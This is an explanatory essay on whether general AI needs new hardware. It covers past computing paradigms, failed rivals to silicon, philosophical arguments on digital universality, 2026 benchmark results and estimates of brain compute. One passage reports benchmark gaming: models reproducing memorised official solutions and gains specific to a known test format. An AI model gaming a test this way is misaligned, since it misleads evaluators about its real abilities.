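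The claim that each computing paradigm reached its limits before the next replaced it fits some cases better than others. Vacuum tubes did reach limits of heat, size and reliability. But ENIAC overtook the best relay machine within two years, before relay computers had reached their limits or become standard anywhere. Separate transistors were limited by the wiring between them, though the transistor itself could still be improved for decades.

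By the definition used here, the integrated circuit was a better way to make transistors rather than a new substrate, which leaves three changes of substrate instead of four. It uses the same device (a transistor) and the same signal (a voltage) as the machines just before it, but factories made and connected the parts differently. Anyone who does count it should probably also count the move from bipolar transistors, in which a small current controls a larger one, to CMOS, in which a voltage controls the current. IBM moved its mainframes to CMOS in the 1990s because bipolar chips ran too hot. The move to CMOS changed the physics of the switch more than the integrated circuit did, but it isn't on Kurzweil's list.

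His claim that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade also conflicts with the record. Tubes and separate transistors each lasted about ten years as the standard device, but by his own dates integrated circuits last about sixty.

### Continuing without a new device

Even if the long trend is real, it may continue without new devices. Stacking is one alternative already in commercial use. Samsung began mass-producing flash memory with 24 layers of cells in 2013, and manufacturers now sell chips with more than 300. In 2001 Kurzweil listed three-dimensional silicon among his candidates for the sixth paradigm, so by that version it has partly arrived. By 2009 he was describing the sixth paradigm as molecular, self-organising circuits, which no company sells.

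Specialisation is another. GPUs and TPUs made neural networks far cheaper to run with the same kind of transistor that CPUs use.

The last factor is spending, the N in Kurzweil's model. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used two GPUs in 2012, and the largest training runs now use up to 100,000. That 50,000-fold increase is more than 15 doublings, on top of the improvement in each chip. Spending cannot keep growing at that rate for long, but it can make up for a slowdown in the hardware for years. Kurzweil's argument relies on pressure to find a successor, and this spending weakens that pressure.

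### The challengers that lost to silicon

The five paradigms are all technologies that succeeded. Since the 1950s, several well-funded devices meant to replace the transistor in general-purpose logic, or the silicon in it, have failed.

In the mid-1950s, Dudley Buck of MIT developed the cryotron, a switch made of a superconducting wire with a second wire wound around it. A current in the winding creates a magnetic field that destroys the first wire's superconductivity, so the wire gains electrical resistance. Buck estimated that a large computer made of cryotrons would fill one cubic foot and use half a watt, not counting refrigeration, which required liquid helium at about four degrees above absolute zero. Early cryotrons were also slow, and the thin-film versions were hard to make uniformly. By the time researchers had improved them, integrated circuits were small and worked at room temperature.

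**Josephson junctions** are switches made from two superconductors separated by a very thin insulating layer. They switch within trillionths of a second and use very little power. IBM worked on a Josephson computer for well over a decade and stopped in 1983. Its engineers had trouble making a fast enough memory chip, and silicon was improving so quickly that the finished machine would have had only a small lead. Josephson junctions are still used in magnetic sensors and in some quantum processors.

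Gallium arsenide promised faster transistors than silicon because electrons move through it about six times more easily. Seymour Cray, the leading supercomputer designer of his time, built the Cray-3 from it. His company delivered one machine, in 1993, and went bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide wafers were brittle and expensive, and unlike silicon, the material does not form an excellent insulator when heated in oxygen. CMOS saves power by pairing a transistor that carries electrons with one that carries "holes", the gaps that missing electrons leave, and holes move no faster in gallium arsenide than in silicon. The material's main market became radio chips for mobile phones.

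**Optical logic.** Beams of light can cross without disturbing each other, so in the 1980s researchers hoped to build computers with thousands of parallel light signals. A Bell Labs team led by Alan Huang showed a small optical processor in 1990. But because beams don't normally affect each other, one can switch another only inside a material that makes them interact, and that took more energy than switching a transistor. An optical switch also can't easily be much smaller than the wavelength of its light, which is close to a micrometre, and transistors kept shrinking far below that. Today's optical chips for neural networks mostly avoid the switching problem because they do analogue arithmetic instead of logic.

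A carbon nanotube transistor replaces the silicon channel, the part that carries the current, with nanotubes. According to *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues, 2025), electrons enter this channel about four times faster than in silicon and can travel more than a micrometre without scattering backwards. The tubes are also thin enough for the gate to control them well. However, about a third of tubes are metallic when growth is uncontrolled, and metallic tubes never switch off. A competitive transistor also needs 50 to 200 parallel tubes per micrometre of width. The devices measured so far turn off less sharply than silicon, needing 73 to 94 millivolts at the gate to cut the leakage current tenfold, against 65 to 70 for silicon and a theoretical minimum of 60.

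According to Snowberger, IBM gave up on carbon nanotubes. Others continue to work on them, and *ZettaLith* (2025) suggests that basic commercial processes might emerge in the mid-to-late 2020s, with high-yield manufacturing later. Nanotubes may be more promising alongside silicon. IEEE Spectrum's *How We'll Put a Carbon Nanotube Computer in Your Hand* had already proposed building nanotube circuits directly on top of silicon ones, which is possible because nanotube circuits can be made at temperatures too low to damage the chip below. Carnegie Mellon University (2025) describes a chip of this kind, made in SkyWater's commercial factory, with four times the computing throughput of a comparable design of the same area without nanotubes. The chip uses a 90 to 130 nanometre process, a generation that was leading-edge for silicon in the early 2000s.

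Gallium arsenide and nanotube transistors are still transistors, so neither would count as a new substrate here. Adopting them would have changed much less of the machine than cryotrons or optical logic, yet they still failed to replace silicon. A newer candidate of this type has a channel made from sheets a few atoms thick. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that imec, ASML and TSMC made such transistors on standard production tools, and that 94% of them worked. That is good for a research device but very far from a product. If each transistor independently works with probability 0.94, the chance that 100 in a row all work is about 0.2%.

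Most of these challengers were competing with silicon that kept improving while they were being developed. Suppose a new device is ten times better than silicon today but needs ten years of development. If silicon doubles every two years, it improves 32-fold in that time, and the new device arrives about three times worse. If silicon doubles every five years, as IBM's two chips suggest, it improves only fourfold, and the new device arrives 2.5 times better. This supports Kurzweil's view, and it means past failures probably overstate how hard the next challenge will be.

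### A yearly rate, and how little it settles

Kurzweil's list has four changes of substrate between 1890 and 1970, or 0.05 a year. There have been none in the 56 years since. Because a rate of zero would wrongly imply that another change is impossible, a common fix is to add one event to the count, as if a change were happening now, which gives 1/56, or about 0.018 a year.

The table shows how much the answer depends on how changes are counted. The ranges cover the rates compatible with each record at the 95% level, assuming that changes happen at random with a constant chance per year.

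| Record | Changes | Years | Rate per year | Compatible range | Chance of a change in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1970 | 4 | 80 | 0.050 | 0.014–0.128 | 39% |
| 1890–1970, without the integrated circuit | 3 | 80 | 0.038 | 0.008–0.110 | 31% |
| 1970–2026, with one change added | 0 + 1 | 56 | 0.018 | 0–0.066 | 16% |
| 1890–2026 | 4 | 136 | 0.029 | 0.008–0.075 | 25% |
| 1890–2026, without the integrated circuit | 3 | 136 | 0.022 | 0.005–0.064 | 20% |

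The ranges for 1890–1970 and for the years since overlap between 0.014 and 0.066, so any single rate in that interval is compatible with both records. At the old rate of 0.05 changes a year, the chance of seeing no change in 56 years is e^(−0.05 × 56), or about 6%. That suggests the rate has fallen, but it isn't conclusive, especially since 1970 became the dividing line only because the changes stopped there. Some statisticians prefer to add half an event instead of a whole one, which would halve the recent rate to 0.009. Leaving out relays as well as integrated circuits, because relays never became standard, would halve the early rate to 0.025.

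The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful. In 1950 the computer industry was tiny, and a new device had to compete with a few hand-built machines. Today it has to compete with chips made in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars and supported by decades of software. But AI developers now spend enough on one kind of arithmetic to pay for hardware that does nothing else. The rate is also based only on devices that took over computing as a whole, which a new substrate for AI would not have to do. GPUs became standard for neural networks within a few years while CPUs went on running almost everything else.

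## Can a digital computer do everything general intelligence requires?

How often the industry has changed devices cannot show whether digital machines are capable of general intelligence at all. The usual argument that they are has four premises:

1. **Universality.** Given enough time and memory, one digital machine can do anything that any other digital machine can do.
2. **The physical Church-Turing thesis.** A digital machine can simulate any physical process to any finite accuracy.
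3. **The brain as a physical process.** People's intelligence comes from physical processes, mostly in the brain.
4. **Substrate independence.** The ability to do intellectual work depends on the pattern of processing and not on the material that carries it out.

If the following four claims hold, some program on an ordinary digital computer could do all the intellectual work people do. Universality is a mathematical theorem. Substrate independence is a philosophical claim, and a fairly safe one when applied to intellectual work rather than conscious experience. The physical Church-Turing thesis is empirical, because a physical process that no digital machine could simulate would refute it. The claim that the brain works by physical processes is also empirical, but few people in this debate deny it.

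### Where the premises come from

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. A rule might be "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move right and go to state 5". The table is a list of symbols, so it can go on another machine's tape. Turing designed a universal machine that can imitate any other by reading its table from the tape. It looks up the rule that fits the imitated machine's current state and symbol, follows it, records the new state and repeats. A phone running games written for a 1980s console imitates the console in much the same way. Real computers have limited memory, so they are universal only for tasks that fit in it.

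Turing and the logician Alonzo Church also argued that these machines can calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. This original Church-Turing thesis is about procedures, not brains. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version, in which a universal machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* argues against treating Deutsch's principle as the real basis of the older thesis. If that argument is right, the long success of the older thesis does not establish the physical one.

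"Perfectly" is also too strong for ordinary computers. Landgrebe and Smith note in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that Deutsch showed a classical Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he introduced a universal quantum computer that could. The universality argument needs only the weaker claim described in *Simulation Quantization* (2014), that computation can approximate any physical process as closely as a given case requires. As far as anyone knows, digital machines can do that for quantum systems too, but very slowly. Describing 50 interacting two-state particles can take 2^50 numbers, about a quadrillion.

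A digital simulation of the brain should need only finite accuracy, because the brain is itself noisy. A mathematician whose temperature rises by a hundredth of a degree can still do mathematics. Small errors can grow quickly in a system like the brain, so a simulated brain would soon have different thoughts from the original, but it would think about as well.

The physical thesis could still be false. Some solutions to Einstein's equations, called Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, would let an observer learn in a finite time the result of a computation that runs forever. *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* uses them to argue that claims like the physical thesis can depend on the background theory of physics. It separately states the thesis that matters for AGI, that the human brain realises only functions a Turing machine can compute. This narrower thesis could be true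 even if the universe allowed such computations elsewhere.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the main argument for substrate independence in the 1960s. An octopus and a human can both be hungry although their nervous systems are very different, so hunger can't be identical to one kind of nerve tissue. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Putnam proposed that a mental state is like a state in a Turing machine's table, which is defined by what leads to it and what it leads to.

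A thought experiment supports the same point for behaviour. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron with a small device that responds to every input with the same signals at the same times. The neighbouring neurons still receive the same signals, so the patient speaks and works as before. If the surgeon repeats this for every neuron, and each device contains a digital chip, the result is a digital machine that does everything the patient did. This argument requires the physical thesis only for single neurons and any chemical signals that pass between them. A skill could still be hard to copy from one device to another, as in what Hinton calls mortal computation, but that is a separate question from whether a digital machine could have the skill.

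Putnam later turned against his own theory. In 1988 he argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, under the right labels. "Implementing the right computation" would then mean nothing, because a rock would do it too. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that an implementation has to respond correctly when someone changes the inputs. After a rock has warmed in the sun, someone can label its states "2, 3, 5" and call that an addition, but they can't then give the rock 7 and 1 and get 8. This reply seems right, so Putnam's argument is not a good reason to doubt digital AGI.

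### What the conclusion leaves out

The conclusion does not cover speed or the resources required. *Instant Computing* separates the question of what machines can compute from a stronger claim, which it disputes. This claim, the Extended Church-Turing thesis, is that a suitable machine can simulate any physical system with at most a polynomial slowdown, so simulating n steps of the system might take n² or n³ steps but never 2^n.

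Landgrebe and Smith put the number of interacting particles in a brain at roughly 10^26. If a simulation needed one operation per particle every 10^-15 seconds, simulating one second of thought would take 10^41 operations. A supercomputer that does 10^18 operations a second would need about three million billion years. Nobody proposes to build AGI this way, and a much coarser program could probably do the same work. The universality argument doesn't show how coarse the program can be, so it is compatible with digital AGI needing little computation or a hopelessly impractical amount.

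### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine can match a human mind, because of a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. It goes like this:

1. A formal system F is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for proving things from them. Suppose F covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, so it never proves a statement and its opposite.
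2. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in F".
3. If F proved G, it would be proving something false about its own proofs, and this leads to a contradiction. So F can't prove G, and G is therefore true.
4. A machine that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system F. It can't prove its own G, but a human mathematician can see that G is true.
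5. So the mathematician is not that machine. The same reasoning works for every machine.

The weak point is the fourth step. The mathematician knows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. This is easy enough for a simple F, but an F that captured all of a person's mathematical reasoning would be too large for anyone to check. Mathematicians also make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, believed that his system for arithmetic was sound until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it in 1902.

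The argument also assumes that a machine asserts only what it can prove. A transistor follows strict rules, but a program running on transistors can guess, make errors and correct them later, and language models do this constantly. Turing said in 1947 that nobody should expect a machine to be both infallible and intelligent. Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously, that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve, and his theorem doesn't show which is true.

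*Turing Machines cannot simulate the human mind* (Muraleedharan, 2022) makes a similar claim, that people can solve decision problems that Turing machines can't. Establishing this would require showing that people can reliably answer every case of such a problem, and there is no sign that they can for the best-known one, the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops, and people have no such method either. For example, a simple program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to determine whether this program would stop.

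### Quantum processes in the brain

Penrose accepted that the mind is physical, so he concluded that some physical process must be impossible to compute. This follows from his premises. *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?* (2012) connects physics to human calculation using hypotheses from Robert Rosen. If every physical system has a faithful model that a Turing machine can compute, then anything a person can reliably calculate is also computable, since a person is a physical system. Anyone who denies that conclusion must deny that every physical system has such a model.

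Penrose thinks the exception is the collapse of quantum states, which he attributes to gravity. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the brain uses this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. This would require a microtubule to stay in a superposition, a quantum combination of several states, long enough to affect a neuron.

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how long quantum superpositions in the brain could last. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have those ions in two places at once, and their positions would almost immediately affect nearby ions and water molecules. This would destroy the superposition, a process called decoherence. Tegmark estimated that it takes about 10^-20 seconds for a neuron and 10^-13 seconds for a microtubule. Neurons work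 over thousandths to tenths of a second, at least ten billion times longer than the microtubule estimate.

Tegmark's estimate for microtubules is disputed. Hameroff and two colleagues argued in 2002 that he had calculated the wrong superposition. Their corrected figure, between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds, was still hundreds of times shorter than the 25 milliseconds their theory needs, and they relied on further shielding inside the cell to make up the difference.

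Even long-lived quantum states in the brain would not establish Penrose's conclusion. Ordinary quantum mechanics is computable, so a digital machine could still simulate such a brain, though perhaps too slowly to be useful. In that case, speed would be a reason to use quantum processors. Penrose's stronger claim needs new physics, which nobody has observed. Muraleedharan also uses quantum collapse, to generate sequences that no Turing machine can compute. A fair coin tossed forever almost certainly does that too, and anyone can attach a source of random bits to a digital computer, but random bits do not make an undecidable problem decidable.

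### Networks with real-valued weights

The mathematician Hava Siegelmann proposed another way to go beyond Turing machines. In the 1990s she and Eduardo Sontag proved that a neural network with feedback connections can compute whatever a Turing machine can if its weights are fractions, and more if its weights are real numbers with infinitely many digits. This result looks like an argument for analogue hardware, because a digital machine can't store such a weight exactly.

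The network's extra power comes from answers stored in the digits of a weight. Suppose all possible programs are numbered, and the weight's nth binary digit is 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. The network can read the digits one at a time by repeated doubling. If the weight is 0.1011 in binary, doubling it gives 1.011, so the first digit is 1. The network then drops the 1 and doubles what is left to read the next digit. With enough doublings, it can look up whether any given program stops, which no Turing machine can work out for every program.

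Every doubling also doubles any error in the weight. Bush's differential analyser was accurate to about one part in a thousand, which would give about ten correct binary digits. Physicists have measured the magnetism of the electron to about one part in ten trillion, one of the most precise measurements in science. That is only about 43 binary digits, which a digital chip can easily store. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that, with realistic noise, such networks can compute no more than finite automata, which are less powerful than Turing machines.

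Somebody would also have to set the weight to exactly the right value, which requires knowing the answers. *Hypercomputation* describes a possible universe in which physics goes beyond what Turing machines can compute, but nobody can use the extra power to build a better machine. Siegelmann's theorem is correct, but there is no reason to think that an analogue chip or a brain could use it.

### Systems too complex to model

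Landgrebe and Smith raise a different objection. They accept strict materialism and agree that a computer could run a model of the brain if someone had one, but they claim that obtaining such a model is impossible. Simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require its exact equations, its starting state, and a description of the environment with which it constantly exchanges energy and information. They also correctly call the physical Church-Turing thesis a conjecture, not a theorem.

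They then argue that learning from data can't replace such a model, because people and their surroundings are "non-ergodic". In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average across many parallel copies. They illustrate non-ergodicity with a repeated bet that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, but one win and one loss multiply a single player's wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. Machine learning assumes that the data a system receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data, so in a world that keeps changing, good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

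Success is still possible without a guarantee, though. People also learn from the past and have no guarantee about the future. A program also doesn't have to bet naively. If it stakes only a quarter of its wealth each round, a win multiplies the total by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, so its wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith fairly warn that the toy bet doesn't generalise to real complex systems, but that also limits what the bet shows about machines.

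Requiring a model of the brain is also too strong. Engineers train neural networks without first writing down how people do the task, and evolution produced brains without a model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith are right that an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events, but each person's life is also only one course of events.

Their argument does not support the case for a new substrate. They write that it is "not a claim about computational speed or hardware". If they are right, engineers could not build AGI from optical or analogue circuits either, except perhaps by growing a system that nobody has to model.

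### Simulation, understanding and experience

The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that simulating a process does not reproduce it, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. In his best-known example, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for shuffling symbols. The answers are perfect, but the person does not understand them. Since a computer also only shuffles symbols, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

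Critics have mostly replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook, and not to the person. This dispute is still unresolved after more than four decades, but AGI as defined here does not depend on it. A simulated storm gets nothing wet because a storm's effects are physical, but intellectual work produces information, which a simulation does produce. A simulated calculator that adds 2 and 3 gives the same 5 as a physical one, and a proof is valid whether or not its author understood it. Searle grants the point that matters for AGI, because the room in his example gives perfect answers.

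His later argument concerns the symbols. In a version that Ma and Kanai report, someone can read the same changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as stock-market prices, so it isn't either one until somebody interprets it. Ma and Kanai agree that these labels depend on an interpreter, but point out that a voltage opens or closes a transistor whatever anyone calls it. This is enough for an AGI, since the chip's physical organisation determines its output.

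Searle's positive view, biological naturalism, ties consciousness to the causal powers of living brains. Anil Seth and others have related views that emphasise metabolism and how organisms maintain themselves. These are claims about experience, so someone could hold all of them and still expect a digital machine to write software, run a company and prove theorems without experiencing anything. A biological naturalist could add that some intellectual work requires experience, but that would be a claim about ability, and testing it would mean finding a task that machines without experience fail at.

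Experts who think digital machines could be conscious also treat consciousness and general intelligence as separate questions. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people from AI research, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Their median estimate was 90% that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. Yet 89% thought such systems were unlikely to arrive before AGI, so most could imagine AGI without subjective experience. The survey probably over-represents people who take digital consciousness seriously, so the 90% is weak evidence about expert opinion in general.

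### How digital systems did on tests of general reasoning

Arguments about whether machines can do something in principle matter less once machines do it. ARC-AGI-3 is a useful case because its designers meant it to expose what AI systems lacked. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, describes the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) as a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan.

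The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how ARC-AGI-3 was scored at its launch in March 2026. The score for a level was the number of actions a good human beginner took divided by the number the AI took, with the result squared and capped at 100%. An AI that needed 100 actions where the human needed 10 therefore got 1%. People had solved all 135 games, and the best AI scored 0.37%.

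Within six months, a digital system had a nearly perfect score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from September, each using a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the "provider adapter" harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. It took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by writing them down as compact logical statements.

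| Model | Score published in 2026 | ARC Prize's common harness | With the provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

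The standard-harness scores for the last two models and for Gemini 4 Argon come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report on the foundation's December results. Its 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra matches ARC Prize's published results list. The list gives 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without the harness used, but it can't have been the standard one if Faisal's 81.2% is right.

The choice of harness matters a great deal for judging how intelligent the model itself is. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet argues that general settings available to every customer are fair, while a harness built for the benchmark is not. The choice matters much less for the question of substrate, since every harness is also software on digital chips, and a digital machine scored 100% either way.

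A high score might come from preparation instead of general ability. Landgrebe and Smith make this argument against benchmarks at length. In one of their examples, OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test and found that 59.4% were seriously flawed and that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for official scores, so memorising them is much harder, but companies can still train on games of the same type.

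The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic already knew the format of the ARC-AGI-3 test when it built Opus 5. The model improved on its predecessor much less on Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore probably specific to the kind of game that test uses.

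FrontierMath Tier 4 tests something closer to Penrose's subject. Epoch AI, a research institute, built it from research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 set of 43 problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI reports the score as 98%. The two sets differ, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise from 5%.

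### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is stricter than the definition used here because it covers learning speed and is not limited to intellectual work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the foundation was "not claiming that it is AGI" and that its co-founder Mike Knoop saw too little evidence for the label. One family of games tests only a few of the skills in the definition. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 was still unclaimed in December, according to Faisal, and the best competition entry scored 72.56%.

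Reliability is one of several abilities still in dispute. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's figure that the new Astra answered 62.5% of a set of financial-analysis questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Astra would be right on about 91% of attempts. A good analyst can check the work until it is right, and it isn't clear how often the model would do so.

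Invention is another. The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones, Faisal reports.

Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that language models learn by slow repetition, the way people acquire habits, and lack the brain's explicit memory, which can store an event after one exposure. He thinks long-term planning and knowledge of one's own thinking depend on explicit memory. He proposes adding an artificial version to the models and sets out its computational requirements. If he is right, the models need a different design but could run on the same chips.

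Machines are weakest at physical work, which the definition used here leaves out. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed five dishes in 90 attempts with a dishwasher. They struggled mostly with grasping. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, researchers changed only the control software, and one of OpenAI's Astra models went from standing up three bottles in 5 of 10 attempts to doing so in all 10.

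### What the results do to the claim of impossibility

Test results count against an impossibility claim to the extent that the claim predicted failure. A claim that digital machines could never explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its rules would now be false. Landgrebe and Smith's claim is harder to refute. They say that machines can't cope with open-ended situations, and a game with fixed rules is the kind of system they think mathematics can describe. FrontierMath results can't refute Penrose's claim either, because for any finite list of problems with definite answers, some program gives all the right answers.

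A claim that no test can refute also doesn't help predict which tasks digital machines will fail at. People who wanted to show a limit had to name a task, and systems on digital chips have since done several of those tasks. This makes it less likely that digital machines face a hidden barrier just beyond the present tests, although only a digital system that did the full range of intellectual work would prove there isn't one.

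The tasks that machines still fail are poor evidence for such a barrier, because low scores have often had other causes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score in July was 7.8%, in a harness that discarded its reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old context instead of cutting it off, the same model scored 38.3%. OpenAI calls this a tripling, so its own starting figure must have been higher than 7.8%. The official score therefore depended heavily on two software settings and did not show a limit of digital chips.

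## Is today's hardware powerful enough to match a human brain?

Even if a digital machine can in principle do everything a brain does, it might be too slow or too expensive to be worth building. Judging that requires an estimate of how much computation the brain does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt at one. Carlsmith wrote it for the research funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software, without assuming that the brain itself works by floating-point arithmetic.

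### Counting synapses and spikes

The brain has about 100 billion neurons. A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike releases chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage, and if that voltage gets high enough, that neuron fires too. The strength of a synapse acts roughly like a weight in an artificial neural network.

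The main estimate multiplies three numbers:

1. **Synapses.** The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15.
2. **Spikes.** Each synapse receives about 0.1 to 1 spikes a second on average, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses every second.
3. **Arithmetic.** Each of those events takes between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce, so the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Neurons fire slowly mostly because the brain's energy supply is limited. According to a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, neurons averaging 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Several older estimates assumed 100 spikes a second, which made their results at least a hundred times higher.

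One FLOP per event is enough if a spike only adds the synapse's weight to the next cell's voltage. The upper figure of 100 allows for more detail, such as modeling how the current at a synapse fades over about 20 milliseconds, which one researcher estimated takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith guesses that learning, which changes the synapses, also takes no more than 100 FLOP per event, but he calls this one of his largest uncertainties.

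A model of the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires. The cost depends on how much detail matters:

| Model of a single neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, as in artificial networks | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model of spiking | 13 every millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the flow of ions | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |
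| Deep network that imitates a detailed simulation of one neuron | 10 million every millisecond | 10^21 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley equations already include more detail than the brain's tasks require, so he sets the top of his range at 10^17 FLOP/s.

These estimates could be too low, because a simulation might have to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived. That would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. The estimates could also be much too high, because counting a machine's parts can greatly overstate how much computing it does. Carlsmith applies the same method to Nvidia's V100, a chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock speed of about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The V100 actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s,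 200,000 times less.

### Scaling up from the retina

Another method estimates the computation done by one fairly well understood part of the brain, then scales up the result. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres carry its output to the brain. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports on an edge or a movement in one patch of the scene, ten times a second. From his work on robot vision, he knew that detecting one edge or movement took a computer about 100 calculations. That gives 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 calculations a second for the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he estimated 10^14 for the whole brain.

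The retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Recent neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times his figure. Scaling these up to the brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on the network and on whether the comparison uses neurons, synapses, weight or energy. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher number, because the networks may be larger than the task requires and nobody has run them for a whole retina. The retina also probably learns less than the rest of the brain, which could make the true figure even higher.

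### Limits from energy and communication

Physics limits how fast the brain can compute. Erasing one bit at body temperature must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, a minimum called the Landauer limit. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. (A 2016 calculation by Anders Sandberg gave 1.6 × 10^22, but it used less than half the correct energy per bit.) If every FLOP-sized step in the brain erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most about 7 × 10^21 of them a second.

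The brain probably operates far below this ceiling. A typical spike in the cortex releases billions of times more heat than erasing a bit requires, and much of that energy goes to carrying a signal along a fibre rather than to computation. The ceiling is therefore useful mainly for ruling out the most extreme estimates.

The last method compares communication in the brain and in supercomputers. AI Impacts estimated how often signals cross connections in the brain, then used a few supercomputers to estimate how many FLOP/s usually accompany that much communication. The result was 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This method assumes that the brain balances communication and arithmetic the way supercomputers do, and there is no particular reason why it should. Carlsmith includes the method but did not check it.

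### Why estimates differ by a factor of a million

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 below 10%. He does not claim that 10^15 is the minimum, or that a computer with that speed would be intelligent. His estimate assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy.

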